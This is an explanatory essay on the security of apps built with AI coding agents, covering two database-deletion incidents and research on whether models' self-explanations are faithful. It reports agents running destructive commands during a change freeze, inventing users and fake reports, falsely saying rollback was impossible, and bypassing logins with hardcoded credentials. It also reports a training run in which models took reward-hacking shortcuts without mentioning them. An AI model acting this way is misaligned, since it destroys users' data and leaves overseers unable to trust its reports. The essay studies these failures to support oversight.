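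A builder may also misunderstand a setting they have seen, and have no reason to ask about it because they think they know what it means. Lovable used to let people mark a project "public". The company admits in *Our response to the April 2026 incident* (2026) that many took this to mean that visitors could see the finished app. The setting also exposed the source code and the builder's whole conversation with the agent, which might contain a pasted key.

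A general question might be enough, though, since an owner can ask "Is this safe to publish?" without having heard of `.gitignore`. An experiment by Deng and colleagues gives this some support. They took 70 of the flaws, restored each project to its state before the flaw appeared, and had an agent repeat the same task under eight conditions, three times each.

The flaw came back in 26 percent of runs when the request was short, like one a non-expert might write. Asking the agent to review its changes lowered the rate only to 24 percent, but asking for code that was "ready for production" lowered it to 11 percent. A detailed request with technical instructions raised the rate to 46 percent, apparently because the agent followed the instructions more literally and used less of its own judgement. A stronger model did no better than the standard one.

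General wording can therefore help a great deal, but a non-expert cannot tell which wording works. "Review your changes", for example, sounds at least as cautious as "ready for production". Only four of the 70 flaws depended on a step by the user, which is too few to show what helps with flaws of that kind.

### Warnings, safe defaults and agents that do the work

The simplest remedy is for the agent to mention the risk without being asked. It often has the information to do so. In the experiment, the flaw returned in 434 runs, and in 90 of these the agent acknowledged the risk but still delivered the insecure code. Often it added a warning or a comment instead of fixing the problem, which left the repair to the user, who is less able to make it.

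Warnings also compete for attention, and people who treat a notification as the next step in a task will click past it. When a builder on Lovable tries to publish an app that uses the platform's own database and has critical flaws, a dialog lists the flaws and lets the builder either ask the agent to fix them or publish anyway. More warnings would catch more flaws but would also include more false alarms, which lead people to ignore warnings.

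The absence of a warning can also mislead builders. According to Lovable's documentation, its automatic checks before publishing cover database rules, known faults in components and certain open connections, but not keys left in the code. A more thorough check looks for those keys, but the builder has to start or schedule it. In *How Lovable protects your apps automatically*, Lovable (2026) tells people building alone that they do not need to know what the database rules are, and advises them to run the thorough check before a public launch. A builder who sees no warnings could reasonably skip the thorough check.

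Safe default settings protect people even if they never read an explanation. *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (Axios, 2026) reports that the security firm Red Access found 380,000 publicly accessible apps and other items that people had made with Lovable, Base44, Replit and Netlify. About 5,000 of them contained sensitive corporate data. Some of the tools made an app public unless its owner changed the setting. Replit's chief executive replied that anyone can change the setting with one click, and Base44 said that owners had deliberately made two of the apps public. The total does not show how many owners made a mistake, but a hospital is unlikely to have published its patients' complaints on purpose. Dor Zvi, who runs Red Access, said, "I don't think it's feasible to educate the whole world around security."

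Making an app private by default does little harm, since an owner who wants visitors soon notices that nobody can get in. Blocking publication can do more, because a false alarm could stop a shop from opening, and its owner could not judge whether the alarm was false. Both platforms make blocking a setting. According to Replit's *Project Security Center* page, an app with a critical flaw still goes live if blocking is off. Lovable turns blocking on by default only in new workspaces for large organisations, the customers most likely to employ someone who understands the flaw. Other owners have to enable it themselves.

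Researchers at Columbia DAPLab argue that agents treat a user's requirements as preferences, and that separate software should enforce them as rules. That would help with requirements someone has thought to write down, but defaults can also change without the owner's knowledge. During 2025, Lovable closed off the conversations and code of public projects. In February 2026, a faulty change to its own systems reopened them to any logged-in user with a link. They stayed open until April, and a project's owner had no obvious way to notice. Security researchers reported the fault, but the outside team handling the reports closed them without a fix because Lovable's instructions still described the access as intended.

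The agent can also take the step itself. When someone pastes a key into Lovable's chat, the platform now detects it and helps them put it in a protected store, and the agent writes code that uses the key only on the server. This is the best arrangement for keys because almost nobody wants to publish one. The explanation to the owner can then be one sentence on where the key is and why it is there. But the platform has to ask who may see an app, because the answer depends on what the app is for. It should ask in terms of the consequence, with a question such as "Should people without a password be able to read your patients' bookings?"

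This approach also has drawbacks. Both companies charge for some automatic repairs. Replit's agent can prepare a repair when someone discovers a fault in a component, but this feature is off by default, and people who do not know that components develop faults are unlikely to turn it on. Even with the feature on, the owner still has to apply the repair and publish the app again. People who never handle a key learn nothing about keys, much as Windows users learned little about updates that installed themselves, and may be unprepared if they move the app to another platform.

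Agents also make some apps less safe while repairing them. Deng and colleagues attributed 100 flaws to repairs or new features that removed a visible problem by weakening a protection. In one case, an agent got around a login error by adding a second way in, with a fixed username and password written into the code. An agent also needs more access to the live system if it is to take more steps for the owner. In July 2025, an agent on Replit used such access to delete a production database.

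## Two deleted databases and what the agents said about them

Replit's agent deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs SaaStr, a community for people who sell business software. He was building an app on Replit by describing what he wanted to the agent, and he posted about his progress online. In April 2026, another agent deleted the database of the company PocketOS. Each owner questioned the agent afterwards and published its answers, so these incidents show how useful an agent's explanation is to someone who has just lost data.

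### Lemkin's app on Replit

Most of the detail comes from Lemkin's own posts and screenshots. On 17 July 2025, his eighth day of building, he complained that the agent had spent the day covering up faults with fake data and reports, according to TechTarget's *Replit AI agent snafu 'shot across the bow' for vibe coding*. The next day he posted that it had deleted his production database. LatestLY's *Replit AI Goes Rogue* (2025) adds that the agent had made up 4,000 users.

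At one point the agent said only that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin last logged in, according to Hackaday's *Vibe Coding Goes Wrong As AI Wipes Entire Database*. When questioned, it admitted running `npm run db:push`, a command that makes a database's structure match the app's code. It said the lost records covered 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Lemkin had ordered a freeze on all changes and, according to SaaStr's account, had given eleven warnings in capital letters.

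The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback feature did not cover databases and that it had destroyed every earlier version. He tried a rollback anyway, and it worked.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on 20 July that an agent working in development had deleted data from the production database. He said the agent had lacked access to the right internal documents, which could explain its false claim about rollback without any intent to deceive. Lemkin could have checked the claim himself. The Stack, a technology news site, points out that Replit's published instructions already said a rollback also reverses database changes.

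Other parts of the story are less certain. SaaStr maintains that the agent tried to conceal the deletion, but Lemkin was complaining about invented data before he reported any deletion, so the fake users may have been unrelated to the deletion. He did not publish his full prompts or sequence of events. The Stack also doubts that "production" is the right word for such a new app.

At the time, a Replit app used one database for both testing and live data. SaaStr admits its team never suspected this. Masad announced that Replit would create separate databases automatically, make the agent search the company's documentation, and add a mode for planning with the agent without changing anything. According to Replit's current documentation, the agent reads live data through a read-only copy, and each production database keeps seven days of history by default. The rollback that recovered Lemkin's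 data now restores only the development database, so using it to fix a live app today would restore the wrong database.

### PocketOS and its hosting company

PocketOS makes software that car-rental firms use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. Its founder, Jer Crane, can read the command that deleted his data, but many of the people at the rental desks who depended on his software were presumably lay users.

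Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* describes how PocketOS lost its production database on Friday 24 April 2026. The coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in staging when it found that some login details did not match. It set out to fix this by deleting a volume, a unit of storage, at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It looked for a token, a key that lets a program give Railway instructions, and found one in an unrelated file that Crane had created to manage web addresses. The agent used this token to send a single request, which deleted the production database within nine seconds, apparently along with its backups, which Railway kept in the same volume.

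The newest backup Crane could find was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and emails. More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell him whether it could recover the missing data.

Four days after the incident, Railway published an account by Abdelwahab, *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. It confirms the request and explains that Railway's API, the interface through which programs send it instructions, carried it out like any other request with a valid token. When a person deleted a volume on Railway's website, the company waited 48 hours and let them cancel. The older route the agent used had no such delay. Railway also kept copies at another site in case of disaster, but the deletion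 had made the backups look unavailable to the customer.

Railway used those copies to restore the data. According to *'Rogue' AI agent went haywire at tech company* (Leib, 2026), Crane said that Railway's chief executive did this within 30 minutes of finding out. Railway has since applied the 48-hour delay to deletions through the API and also delayed the deletion of backups.

Crane says Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says narrower tokens existed, but he concedes that the steps for creating one did not make the choice obvious. In both accounts, Crane did not know that a token he had made for web addresses could delete his database.

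### Which statements mattered for recovery

The agents made two kinds of claims. State claims describe the system and what happened to it, and someone can check them against the database, the log or the conversation. Motive claims describe why the model acted or what it believed at the time, and the user has no way to check them.

| What the agent stated | Kind of claim | How someone could check it | Result |
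|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent: rollback is impossible | State | Try it, or read Replit's instructions | False |
| Replit's agent: it panicked | Motive | The user cannot | Unknown |
| Cursor: nobody asked it to delete anything | State | Read the conversation | True, by Crane's account |
| Cursor: deleting a volume is irreversible | State | Ask Railway | False in this case |
| Cursor: it guessed that only staging would be affected | Motive | The user cannot | Unknown |

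According to SaaStr, the agent's false claim that rollback was impossible nearly prevented Lemkin from recovering his data. Vanlightly, in *Remediation*, considers it lucky that Lemkin went against the agent's advice. Hackaday repeated the false claim, telling its readers that Replit had no rollback features. Whether the agent had "panicked" did not affect the recovery, because the saved version existed either way.

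Some sentences mix motive claims with state claims. In a passage that 80 Level quotes, Replit's agent wrote that it ran the command "because I panicked when I saw the database appeared empty". It added that it had thought the command was safe because Drizzle, a tool for managing databases, had reported "No changes detected". The agent's mention of panic is a motive claim, while its account of Drizzle's message is a state claim that someone could check against a log.

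The remark about the empty database is more important than it looks, though the talk of panic draws attention away from it. If the database was already empty, something else had emptied it and the command did not cause the loss. Or the agent may have looked in the wrong place and then destroyed data that was still there. A copy of the database from just before the command would show which happened, and Replit would then know what to fix.

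At PocketOS, the agent's answers hardly affected the recovery, and reading the instructions would not have helped either. Crane quotes Railway's documentation: "wiping a volume deletes all backups". This was true of the backups customers could see but left out the disaster copies. An agent that reported the page accurately would have told Crane that his recent data was gone. Only Railway's staff could give him the right answer. After a loss like this, a non-expert should therefore ask the company that holds the data before accepting anyone else's word, including the agent's, that it is unrecoverable. Lemkin similarly told Fortune that he would now challenge such a statement instead of relying on it.

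### What each party could have shown beforehand

Lemkin had asked for explanations in advance. His standing instructions to the agent included the line "always show ALL proposed changes before implementing". The agent had access to this line, but nothing else in the system enforced it.

Even if the agent had obeyed, its message might have misled Lemkin. If Drizzle really had reported no changes, the agent would have given him an honest preview saying that the command would change nothing. Replit was in a better position to warn him, because it knew that testing and live data shared one database. It could have displayed a message such as "The agent is working on the same database your visitors use." That would have been true from the first day, and Lemkin could have acted on it without understanding any commands.

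Cursor could have held the request until Crane approved it. Crane quotes Cursor's documentation describing safeguards that can stop commands from altering production. But the request identified the volume only by a string of letters and digits. If the agent had mistaken it for a staging volume, as it later wrote, an approval prompt in the agent's words would probably have repeated the mistake, and Crane might well have approved a prompt such as "Delete the broken staging volume".

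Railway could have looked up what was using the volume and put that in the prompt. Crane wants companies to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, for example by text message or email. For a non-expert, that message would have to read "This will delete the database your live booking system is using", not "Delete volume 3d2c42fb?"

Crane could have been warned even earlier, when he created the token. He would have seen a line on that screen, such as "This token can delete all your databases", before any agent was involved. Some people blamed Crane for giving the agent too much access. He replied, "Didn't give it access, it found it", according to Information Age, the Australian Computer Society's magazine. In practice there is little difference, since an agent that can read a file can use any key inside it. But Crane could only have decided where to keep the token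 safely if he had known what it could do.

### What a delay on deletion achieves

A delay only requires people to notice what a change has done, whereas an approval prompt requires them to predict what it will do. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the deletion. If the present rule had applied, he could have cancelled the deletion that afternoon, probably after a short interruption. Even if he had noticed nothing, the rental firms would have discovered the problem on Saturday morning, well within the 48 hours.

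The delay also works if the agent is wrong about what it is deleting, or gives a false account of the deletion afterwards. People can undo the damage without first finding out why the model acted as it did. This helps non-expert users considerably, because most people can tell that their bookings are missing, even if few could have predicted this from reading the command.

Railway's 48-hour delay may pass before anyone notices a loss, such as the deletion of tax records that a business opens once a year. The delay covers only deletions made through Railway's own controls, so it would not catch a command run inside the database, like the one that deleted the appointments table in the clinic example. Delaying deletions also can't recall a text message or make leaked data private again. Abdelwahab's assurance that this issue can't happen again is reasonable for the route the agent used, but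 a different command could still destroy data.

Replit's seven days of history would cover the clinic's table, provided the owner noticed within a week and had not shortened the period or switched it off. According to Replit's documentation, a restore replaces all the live data with the data from the chosen moment, and afterwards the owner can go further back but not forward again. A clinic that restored Thursday's database on Monday would lose any bookings made in between. It is sensible to look at the old data before deciding, which the owner can do without changing anything. Like the original change, a restore has consequences that need explaining.

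A delay also helps only if the user knows about it. Someone who believes the data is gone for good may let the 48 hours run out. Replit's agent encouraged that belief with a false statement, and Railway's website did so by making backups look unavailable. The company that holds the copy should therefore write the message itself and include the deadline, for instance "You can undo this until 4 p.m. on Sunday."

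### Questions that suggest their own answers

The agents' claims about their motives did not help recover the databases, but a true claim could help prevent another deletion. For example, it could show whether clearer labels on production would have stopped Cursor's agent. However, these claims are hard to trust because of how both owners obtained them.

When Lemkin discovered the loss, he asked the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent said yes and repeated the accusation almost word for word. His question already contained these details, so the answer added little beyond agreement.

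Goedecke offers an explanation in *Do not yell at the language model*. A model produces each message as a plausible continuation of the conversation so far, including its own earlier messages. An accusation makes an admission likely, and each admission makes another more likely. Goedecke thinks this can even cause further mistakes, because the conversation increasingly resembles one with an incompetent assistant. He advises correcting the model briefly and moving on, or starting a new conversation. This is an engineer's opinion and he reports no experiment, but Lemkin's screenshots are consistent with his explanation.

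They also give a reason to press an agent. The agent first reported vaguely that "something happened", which concealed its own part in the loss. Its later admission was more accurate, at least on the fact that Masad confirmed. An agent that agrees with a worried user gives a true answer when the worry is justified, but it may give the same answer when the worry is unfounded, and the user cannot tell which has happened. After a deletion, a user may naturally ask "Is everything gone for good?", and a model that tends to agree may say yes. Lemkin did not publish that part of his prompts, so nobody can tell whether this is how he got the false claim about rollback. The missing documentation may be enough to explain the false claim.

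It is safer to ask for something the user can check, without suggesting an answer. Lemkin could have asked which commands had run on the database since the previous evening, and which saved versions Replit still held. The agent could still have been wrong, but he could have checked its reply against the log and the list of saved versions.

Lemkin's other requests also encouraged dramatic answers. Tom's Hardware's *AI coding platform goes rogue during code freeze* reports that when he asked the agent to score its behaviour on a scale of catastrophe, it gave itself 95 out of 100. Before he discovered the deletion, it had also written an apology email at his request, which he complained contained lies or half-truths. The agent also wrote that it had destroyed "months of work", although he had been building the app for only about nine days. The phrase may include the time someone had spent collecting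 the records, but it also fits an apology that makes the damage sound as serious as the user feels it is.

### Two readings of the PocketOS confession

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database, a more open question than Lemkin's. The agent began its reply by quoting a rule against guessing, written in capitals and with a swear word. It then wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and that it had not checked this or read Railway's documentation. It quoted a second rule, against destructive commands, and concluded that it had violated "every principle" it was given. Crane presented the reply as the agent's testimony, "on the record, in writing".

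He thinks the confession identifies the cause, which was the agent's belief that the volume belonged only to staging. This is somewhat plausible, because the account is specific, the agent had been working in staging, and a human contractor who made the same mistake might describe it in a similar way.

The other reading is that the agent composed an apology from the conversation. By the time Crane asked, the conversation presumably contained the rules, the command and the news that production data was gone. A model could write the whole confession by comparing the three, without any access to what had produced the decision. Much of the confession lists precautions that the agent did not take. A reader could confirm every one of them from a log, but none of them explains why the agent decided to delete the data.

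The agent also claimed too much guilt in its confession. The second rule, as the agent quoted it, prohibits destructive Git commands. A request to Railway is not a Git command, so the agent broke the spirit of the rule but not its wording. Someone looking for the cause would want to know whether the model had treated the rule as irrelevant for this reason, because the remedy would then be to rewrite the rule. The agent did not mention this possibility.

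These details favour the second reading for most of the text, but the agent may still have confused staging with production. A model can reconstruct a cause from the record and get it right, as an outside investigator might. Crane's narrative does not settle the question, because he may have taken the motive from the confession. Both give the same motive and put quotation marks around the word "fix". Abdelwahab writes that the agent "decided that deletion was a reasonable step", but cites no evidence about the model beyond its actions.

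What the agent wrote before it sent the request is better evidence than its apology, because neither the outcome nor Crane's question could have influenced it. *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?*, a post on a forum run by the software company ServiceNow, links to a video in which Crane goes through the session log. If the agent had noted beforehand that this was a staging volume, that would at least show that it made the mistake before the deletion. It would not prove that the mistake caused the deletion, since a model's written reasoning can also leave out what influenced it.

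Two experiments would help decide between the readings. Engineers could repeat the task many times on a harmless copy of the system, labelling the volume as production in half the runs. If the agent deleted the unlabelled volume much more often, that would support its claim to have confused the two. They could also give the complete record to a model that had not been involved and ask it to explain the deletion as if it had been responsible. If that model produced much the same confession, the original confession would not be evidence that the agent knew why it had deleted the data.

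## Testing whether a model's stated reasons are its real reasons

The PocketOS confession may have been a story the model composed afterwards. In *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, Sarkar (2024) argues that this is true of every explanation a model gives of its own output. Other researchers have since tested models' explanations in experiments and found more mixed results.

### Sarkar's argument

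Sarkar, a researcher at Microsoft, reasons in four steps.

1. An explanation of how a model produced an output has to draw on facts about the process, such as the training data, the model's parameters (the numbers it learned in training) or the internal values it computed along the way.
2. When a user asks for an explanation, the model simply runs again and composes another text, a word or part of a word at a time, to suit the request.
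3. The facts about the first run are not available to the model during the second.
4. A text cannot reflect information that the process writing it did not have.

Sarkar concludes that the text a model writes to explain an earlier answer is not an explanation, and calls it an "exoplanation" because it comes from outside the process it describes. Asking for the answer and the explanation in one message may improve the answer, but the part that reads like an explanation still has no link to the mechanism that produced the answer.

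Sarkar's evidence includes *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024), which found that faithfulness depended heavily on the model and the task, and concluded that people cannot generally trust such explanations. That is a good reason for caution, but if faithfulness varies from task to task, "unreliable" describes self-explanation better than "impossible" does.

In Sarkar's main example of harm, a group of New York lawyers filed a brief containing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had tried to check the cases by asking ChatGPT, which told them the cases were real. The harm was serious, but the false statement was not about the model's reasons, and the lawyers could have checked it by looking up the cases.

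Sarkar recommends that a model asked to explain itself should first say that it cannot, and then give arguments for and against its answer. Sarkar also observes that someone who asks a model for a spreadsheet formula needs to know what the formula does much more than how the model arrived at it.

### Where the argument is open to challenge

The third premise is the weakest. Language models usually produce each new word using internal values they have computed for all the earlier text in the conversation, including their own first answer. A model that explains itself in the same conversation can therefore draw on some of the values that led to that answer. Experiments are needed to find out whether it uses them to report its reasons.

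The first premise may also demand too much. Sarkar concedes that people explain their own behaviour without mentioning neurons, and that such explanations usually work. If a human contractor deleted a volume and said "I thought it was staging", most people would accept the reason as long as a clear "production" label would have prevented the deletion. Researchers can apply the same standard to a model by asking what would have changed its decision, without knowing anything about its mechanism.

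### The counterfactual test

A counterfactual is an altered version of what happened. If a stated reason is real, then altering it should alter the decision.

The clinic's agent might claim that it rebuilt the appointments table "to keep the data structure clean". An engineer could take a copy of the system, add to the request that an untidy structure is fine, and run the agent again. If tidiness was the real reason, the agent should now usually add the two columns and leave the bookings alone. If it still rebuilds the table almost every time, something else is causing the decision. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that a single run is not proof, so the engineer needs many.

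Another version of the test uses a reader. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, reason that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases. They compare the accuracy of predictions with and without the explanation:

> gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it
>
> normalised gain = gain ÷ (1 − accuracy without the explanation)

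The second formula gives the share of the reader's mistakes that the explanation removes. A value of 1 means the reader now predicts perfectly, 0 means the explanation did not help, and a negative value means it misled the reader.

To run this test at the clinic, engineers would write 100 variations of the owner's request (the numbers here are invented). In some, the table is empty, and in others it holds thousands of bookings or needs only one new column. The engineers run the agent on each variation and record whether it rebuilds the table. Some readers see only the original request and what the agent did in response. They correctly predict whether it rebuilds the table in 60 of the 100 variations. Other readers also receive one of two explanations.

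| Explanation the reader receives | Correct predictions | Gain | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 of 100 | | |
| "I rebuild a table when a request adds more than one column" | 70 of 100 | 0.70 − 0.60 = 0.10 | 0.10 ÷ 0.40 = 0.25 |
| "I always choose the safest option for your data" | 52 of 100 | 0.52 − 0.60 = −0.08 | −0.08 ÷ 0.40 = −0.20 |

The explanation about columns removes a quarter of the 40 mistakes. The explanation about safety adds eight mistakes, because readers who believe it expect the agent to leave full tables alone. An owner would probably still prefer the safety explanation to the one about columns.

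### Explanations that help a reader predict

Mayne and colleagues ran this test on 18 models, including several from the GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. They turned records from seven public datasets into questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient has heart disease or whether an employee will soon resign. For each question, they picked a similar record from the same dataset, differing in at most two details, and tested whether the readers, five other language models, could predict the model's answer for that record.

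Explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalised gains between 11 and 37 percent. For the best models, they corrected about a third of the readers' mistakes.

But between 5 and 15 percent of the explanations led all five readers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and its stated reason was a principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women changed places, so that continuing would kill the women, it chose to swerve. The principle sounds reasonable, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted that the model would choose to continue again.

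Mayne and colleagues also tested whether a model explains itself better than an outsider could. They gave readers explanations by other models that had reached the same answer, including some stronger than the model under study. The model's own explanations were still more useful. The researchers infer that models have some knowledge of themselves that an outside observer lacks.

That is the best evidence against Sarkar's third premise, but there is another way to account for it. A model that weighs age heavily when judging heart disease may also tend to mention age whenever it writes about heart disease, because it learned both from the same training data. Its explanation would then be informative even though the model had not used any trace of its earlier decision. That might be enough for a user who only wants to know what the model will do next.

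### How CHIVE finds causes by experiment

A patient record contains only a few possible reasons for a model's answer, but an agent working on software has far more to respond to, including the user's wording, its standing instructions and the code itself. In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) studied this messier behaviour. As part of a research programme run by Anthropic, they built CHIVE, a system in which language models look for unexpected behaviour in another model and experiment until they find a likely cause.

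CHIVE starts with a large collection of prompts. Most come from real conversations between people and chatbots, and some involve the model using tools. The model under study responds to each prompt 30 times. An investigating model, usually Claude Opus 4.6, reads the responses and rates how unexpected they are on a scale from 1 to 5. It follows up behaviour that scores at least 3 and appears in at least 30 percent of the responses. It also writes a yes-or-no question that defines the behaviour, and another model uses it to classify every later response.

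In one case, Google's model Gemma 3 had to explain a program containing a function that produces random whole numbers. With the inputs 10 and 2, the function returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's explanation gave the range as 2 to 9. Gemma got the range wrong in 26 of 30 responses.

The investigator then edits the prompt, usually in 10 to 15 separate experiments, and collects 30 new responses each time. The programmer had named the function's two inputs `max` and `min`. When the investigator renamed them `a` and `b`, the mistake appeared in only 1 of 30 responses. With `upper` and `lower`, it appeared in about 57 percent. Removing the rest of the program made little difference, so the surrounding code was not the cause. Adding a comment that explained what the inputs really did lowered the rate only to 73 percent. Gemma apparently relied on the names more than on the arithmetic.

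Finally, a judge scores how well the experiments support the explanation on a scale from 1 to 10. The evaluation included only investigations that scored at least 8.

Some of the causes would be hard for a user to guess. One model invented a file name when it called a tool because it had been instructed to reply with "NO other text". Without that instruction, it replied that the file was missing. In another case, a user asked what goals streamers set on the video site Twitch but did not name a channel. Gemma filled in "xqc", copied from the default setting of a different tool. An agent that fills in a database name this way could change the wrong database, and its owner would have no reason to suspect a default setting.

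### How CHIVE scores explanations

Karvonen and colleagues score predictions about the experiments against the results they measured. They do not treat CHIVE's written explanations as the truth, because a language model wrote those too.

The test uses up to four claims from each investigation. Each claim is that a particular edit would change how often the behaviour occurs by at least 30 percentage points. A claim counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and as false if it was 15 or less. The false claims are plausible because the investigator had thought each one worth testing. A predictor, Claude Opus 4.8 in the main tests, reads the original conversation and estimates the probability that each claim is true.

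With only the conversation, the predictor scored 0.81 for Gemma, meaning it would rate a true claim as more likely than a false one about 81 percent of the time. Guessing would score 0.5. An explanation is useful by this measure if it raises the score. Three tools that read the model's internal activity did not raise it.

The models' own explanations also failed to help predictors. The researchers asked two of Alibaba's Qwen models why they had behaved as they did, and gave the answers to five predictors of varying ability. No predictor did better with the answers than with the conversation alone. The researchers then trained the two models on CHIVE's explanations. The models' new explanations helped the weakest predictors, but they were confident, specific and often wrong, which misled the strongest.

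This contradicts the more encouraging result of Mayne and colleagues. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the tasks may explain the difference. A model judging a patient chooses among a few listed facts, while a strange response in a long conversation may be caused by a single word. An agent's decision to rebuild a table is more like the strange response, so the less encouraging result probably applies better to software changes.

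The two groups also disagree about self-knowledge. Karvonen and colleagues trained two small models to predict the effects of edits, giving each model training data about both. A model with special access to its own workings should have predicted itself better than the other model could after the same training, but neither did. An earlier experiment with the same two models did find this advantage on a narrower task, judging whether a hint had mattered. The effect may be fragile, or it may take more training to appear on varied tasks. Sarkar's claim that a model cannot have such access is therefore too strong, but there is little evidence that a model can use it to explain an unusual decision.

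A CHIVE investigation costs about one or two dollars in fees for the investigating model, so a company could run one after an incident instead of asking the agent to explain what it did. The company would need a harmless copy of the system and a behaviour that recurs. An agent that deletes a database once in a thousand runs would probably not do it in 30 runs, so engineers would need many more runs or a different method to investigate rare accidents.

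### Reasoning written before the decision

Many models now write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. Sarkar's objection about the second run largely doesn't apply to this text because the decision can depend on it, though the text can still omit factors that influenced the decision.

Researchers have mostly tested whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones by planting hints. They give a model an exam question with an added line such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is (B)", then remove the line and ask again. If the answer changes, the hint mattered, and a faithful chain of thought (the model's written reasoning) should have mentioned it. Early experiments found that models often left such hints out, and by 2025 researchers were training models to mention a hint only when it had made a difference. Other researchers found unfaithful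 reasoning in 2025 without planting hints. For example, a model might answer "yes" when asked whether X is greater than Y and "yes" again when asked whether Y is greater than X, and give an argument for each answer.

Both methods depend on the model making mistakes, so they reveal less as models improve. Mayne and colleagues quote Anthropic's 2025 documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5: "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness." Hints are also an unusually simple kind of influence. Karvonen and colleagues cite a training method that improved results by 35 percentage points in tests with hints but by only 2 points on ordinary exam questions. The way a hint reaches the model also matters, according to *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026).

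Hint tests can still show how badly people might be misled by asking a model for its reasons afterwards. Karvonen and colleagues picked cases in which a hint had changed the larger Qwen model's answer, then asked the model to explain that answer. On exam questions, it mentioned the hint 38 percent of the time. In another test, a user asked who was to blame in a personal dispute and gave their own opinion. When that opinion had changed the model's verdict, the model never mentioned it. Claude Opus 4.8, reading the same conversations, attributed the verdict to the user's opinion every time, even when the opinion had made no difference, so neither model's explanations showed when the opinion had mattered.

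In the newer experiments, researchers look for causes that nobody planted. Karvonen and colleagues ran CHIVE on a small Qwen model with written reasoning turned on. One prompt asked the model to choose two shows from a list of 14 and write a story about them. It chose *Phineas and Ferb*, the first show on the list, in all 30 responses, and it mentioned in its reasoning that the show had been a big hit. When the investigator moved the show to the end of the list, the model chose it in only 4 of 30 responses. The show's fame had not changed, so its position had mattered much more.

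In another case, a user asked for an alternative history in which the American president Woodrow Wilson was "the world's first fascist dictator". The model wrote about the real, peace-seeking Wilson in 29 of 30 responses. In 27 of them, its reasoning did not discuss how to portray him. When an invented name replaced Wilson's, only 3 of 30 responses described a peace-seeking president. The model's knowledge of the real Wilson had apparently overridden the request. An agent could ignore a clinic owner's instruction in the same way, and its written reasoning would not show why.

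Karvonen and colleagues selected these examples by hand, so they show what can happen but not how often. Written reasoning is still useful on average. Predictors scored 0.87 when they could read it and 0.81 in the tests without it, and the reasoning is a plausible cause of the difference. Mayne and colleagues also found that chains of thought helped readers predict what a model would do.

The newest models may provide less of this evidence. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reviews what the leading developers publish about monitorability, meaning how well a monitor can detect misbehaviour by reading a model's reasoning. OpenAI reported "a substantial decrease" in monitorability for GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, which can also do many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor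 than its earlier models, though its reasoning remains readable and informative. Davies and Bearman propose that developers publish five measures, including a faithfulness score. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have between them reported all five, but none has reported all five alone.

### The training run that penalised open discussion

Training can also make written reasoning less honest. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a run in which Google accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning a penalty for taking shortcuts. Taking a shortcut, which researchers call reward hacking, means getting a good score without doing the task as intended. For example, a model might write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers.

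Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) for a small training run that did not contribute to any product. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61 percent less frequent, while features of the solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26 percent more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 percent at the start to 36.4 percent by the end.

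If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26 percent, then for every 100 at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number the model didn't mention in its reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning alone would have thought its behaviour was improving.

In a similar Google run where the model's thoughts were not visible in this way, mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant. This suggests that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline, although with only two small runs, other differences between them could be responsible. After the decline, the model still mentioned almost two-thirds of its shortcuts, so its reasoning was less informative but still had some value. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

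### What happens if a company rewards reassurance

A company that sells an agent to small businesses could easily create a similar pressure by recording how often owners approve a change or give a message a good rating, and then training the agent to earn more approvals. In the clinic example, owners would often refuse the change after reading the message that warns of 412 lost bookings, and would usually approve it after reading the reassuring one.

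The agent could earn more approvals either by no longer deleting tables or by no longer mentioning that it deletes them. If the owner cannot tell the difference, training rewards both equally. Leaving out a sentence may also be easier to learn than writing a better change. This could happen without anyone at the company intending it, and the company would see satisfaction rise until a patient arrived for an appointment that had been deleted.

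Google's run is only indirect evidence for this. It penalised reasoning, while the company would be rewarding messages to customers. Owners' ratings are also a less consistent signal than automated grading. But the risk is similar, because both kinds of training act on what the model writes about its behaviour and only loosely on the behaviour itself.

The company could reduce the risk by grading the change and the message separately. It could grade each change by its result on a copy of the customer's data. It could then grade the message by whether readers who see it predict that result better than readers who don't. A message that hides a deletion would score zero or less, even if owners liked it. The company should also test messages on cases not used in training, since the Qwen models that learned from CHIVE's explanations became more specific without becoming reliable.

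## Reading a model's reasons from its internal activity

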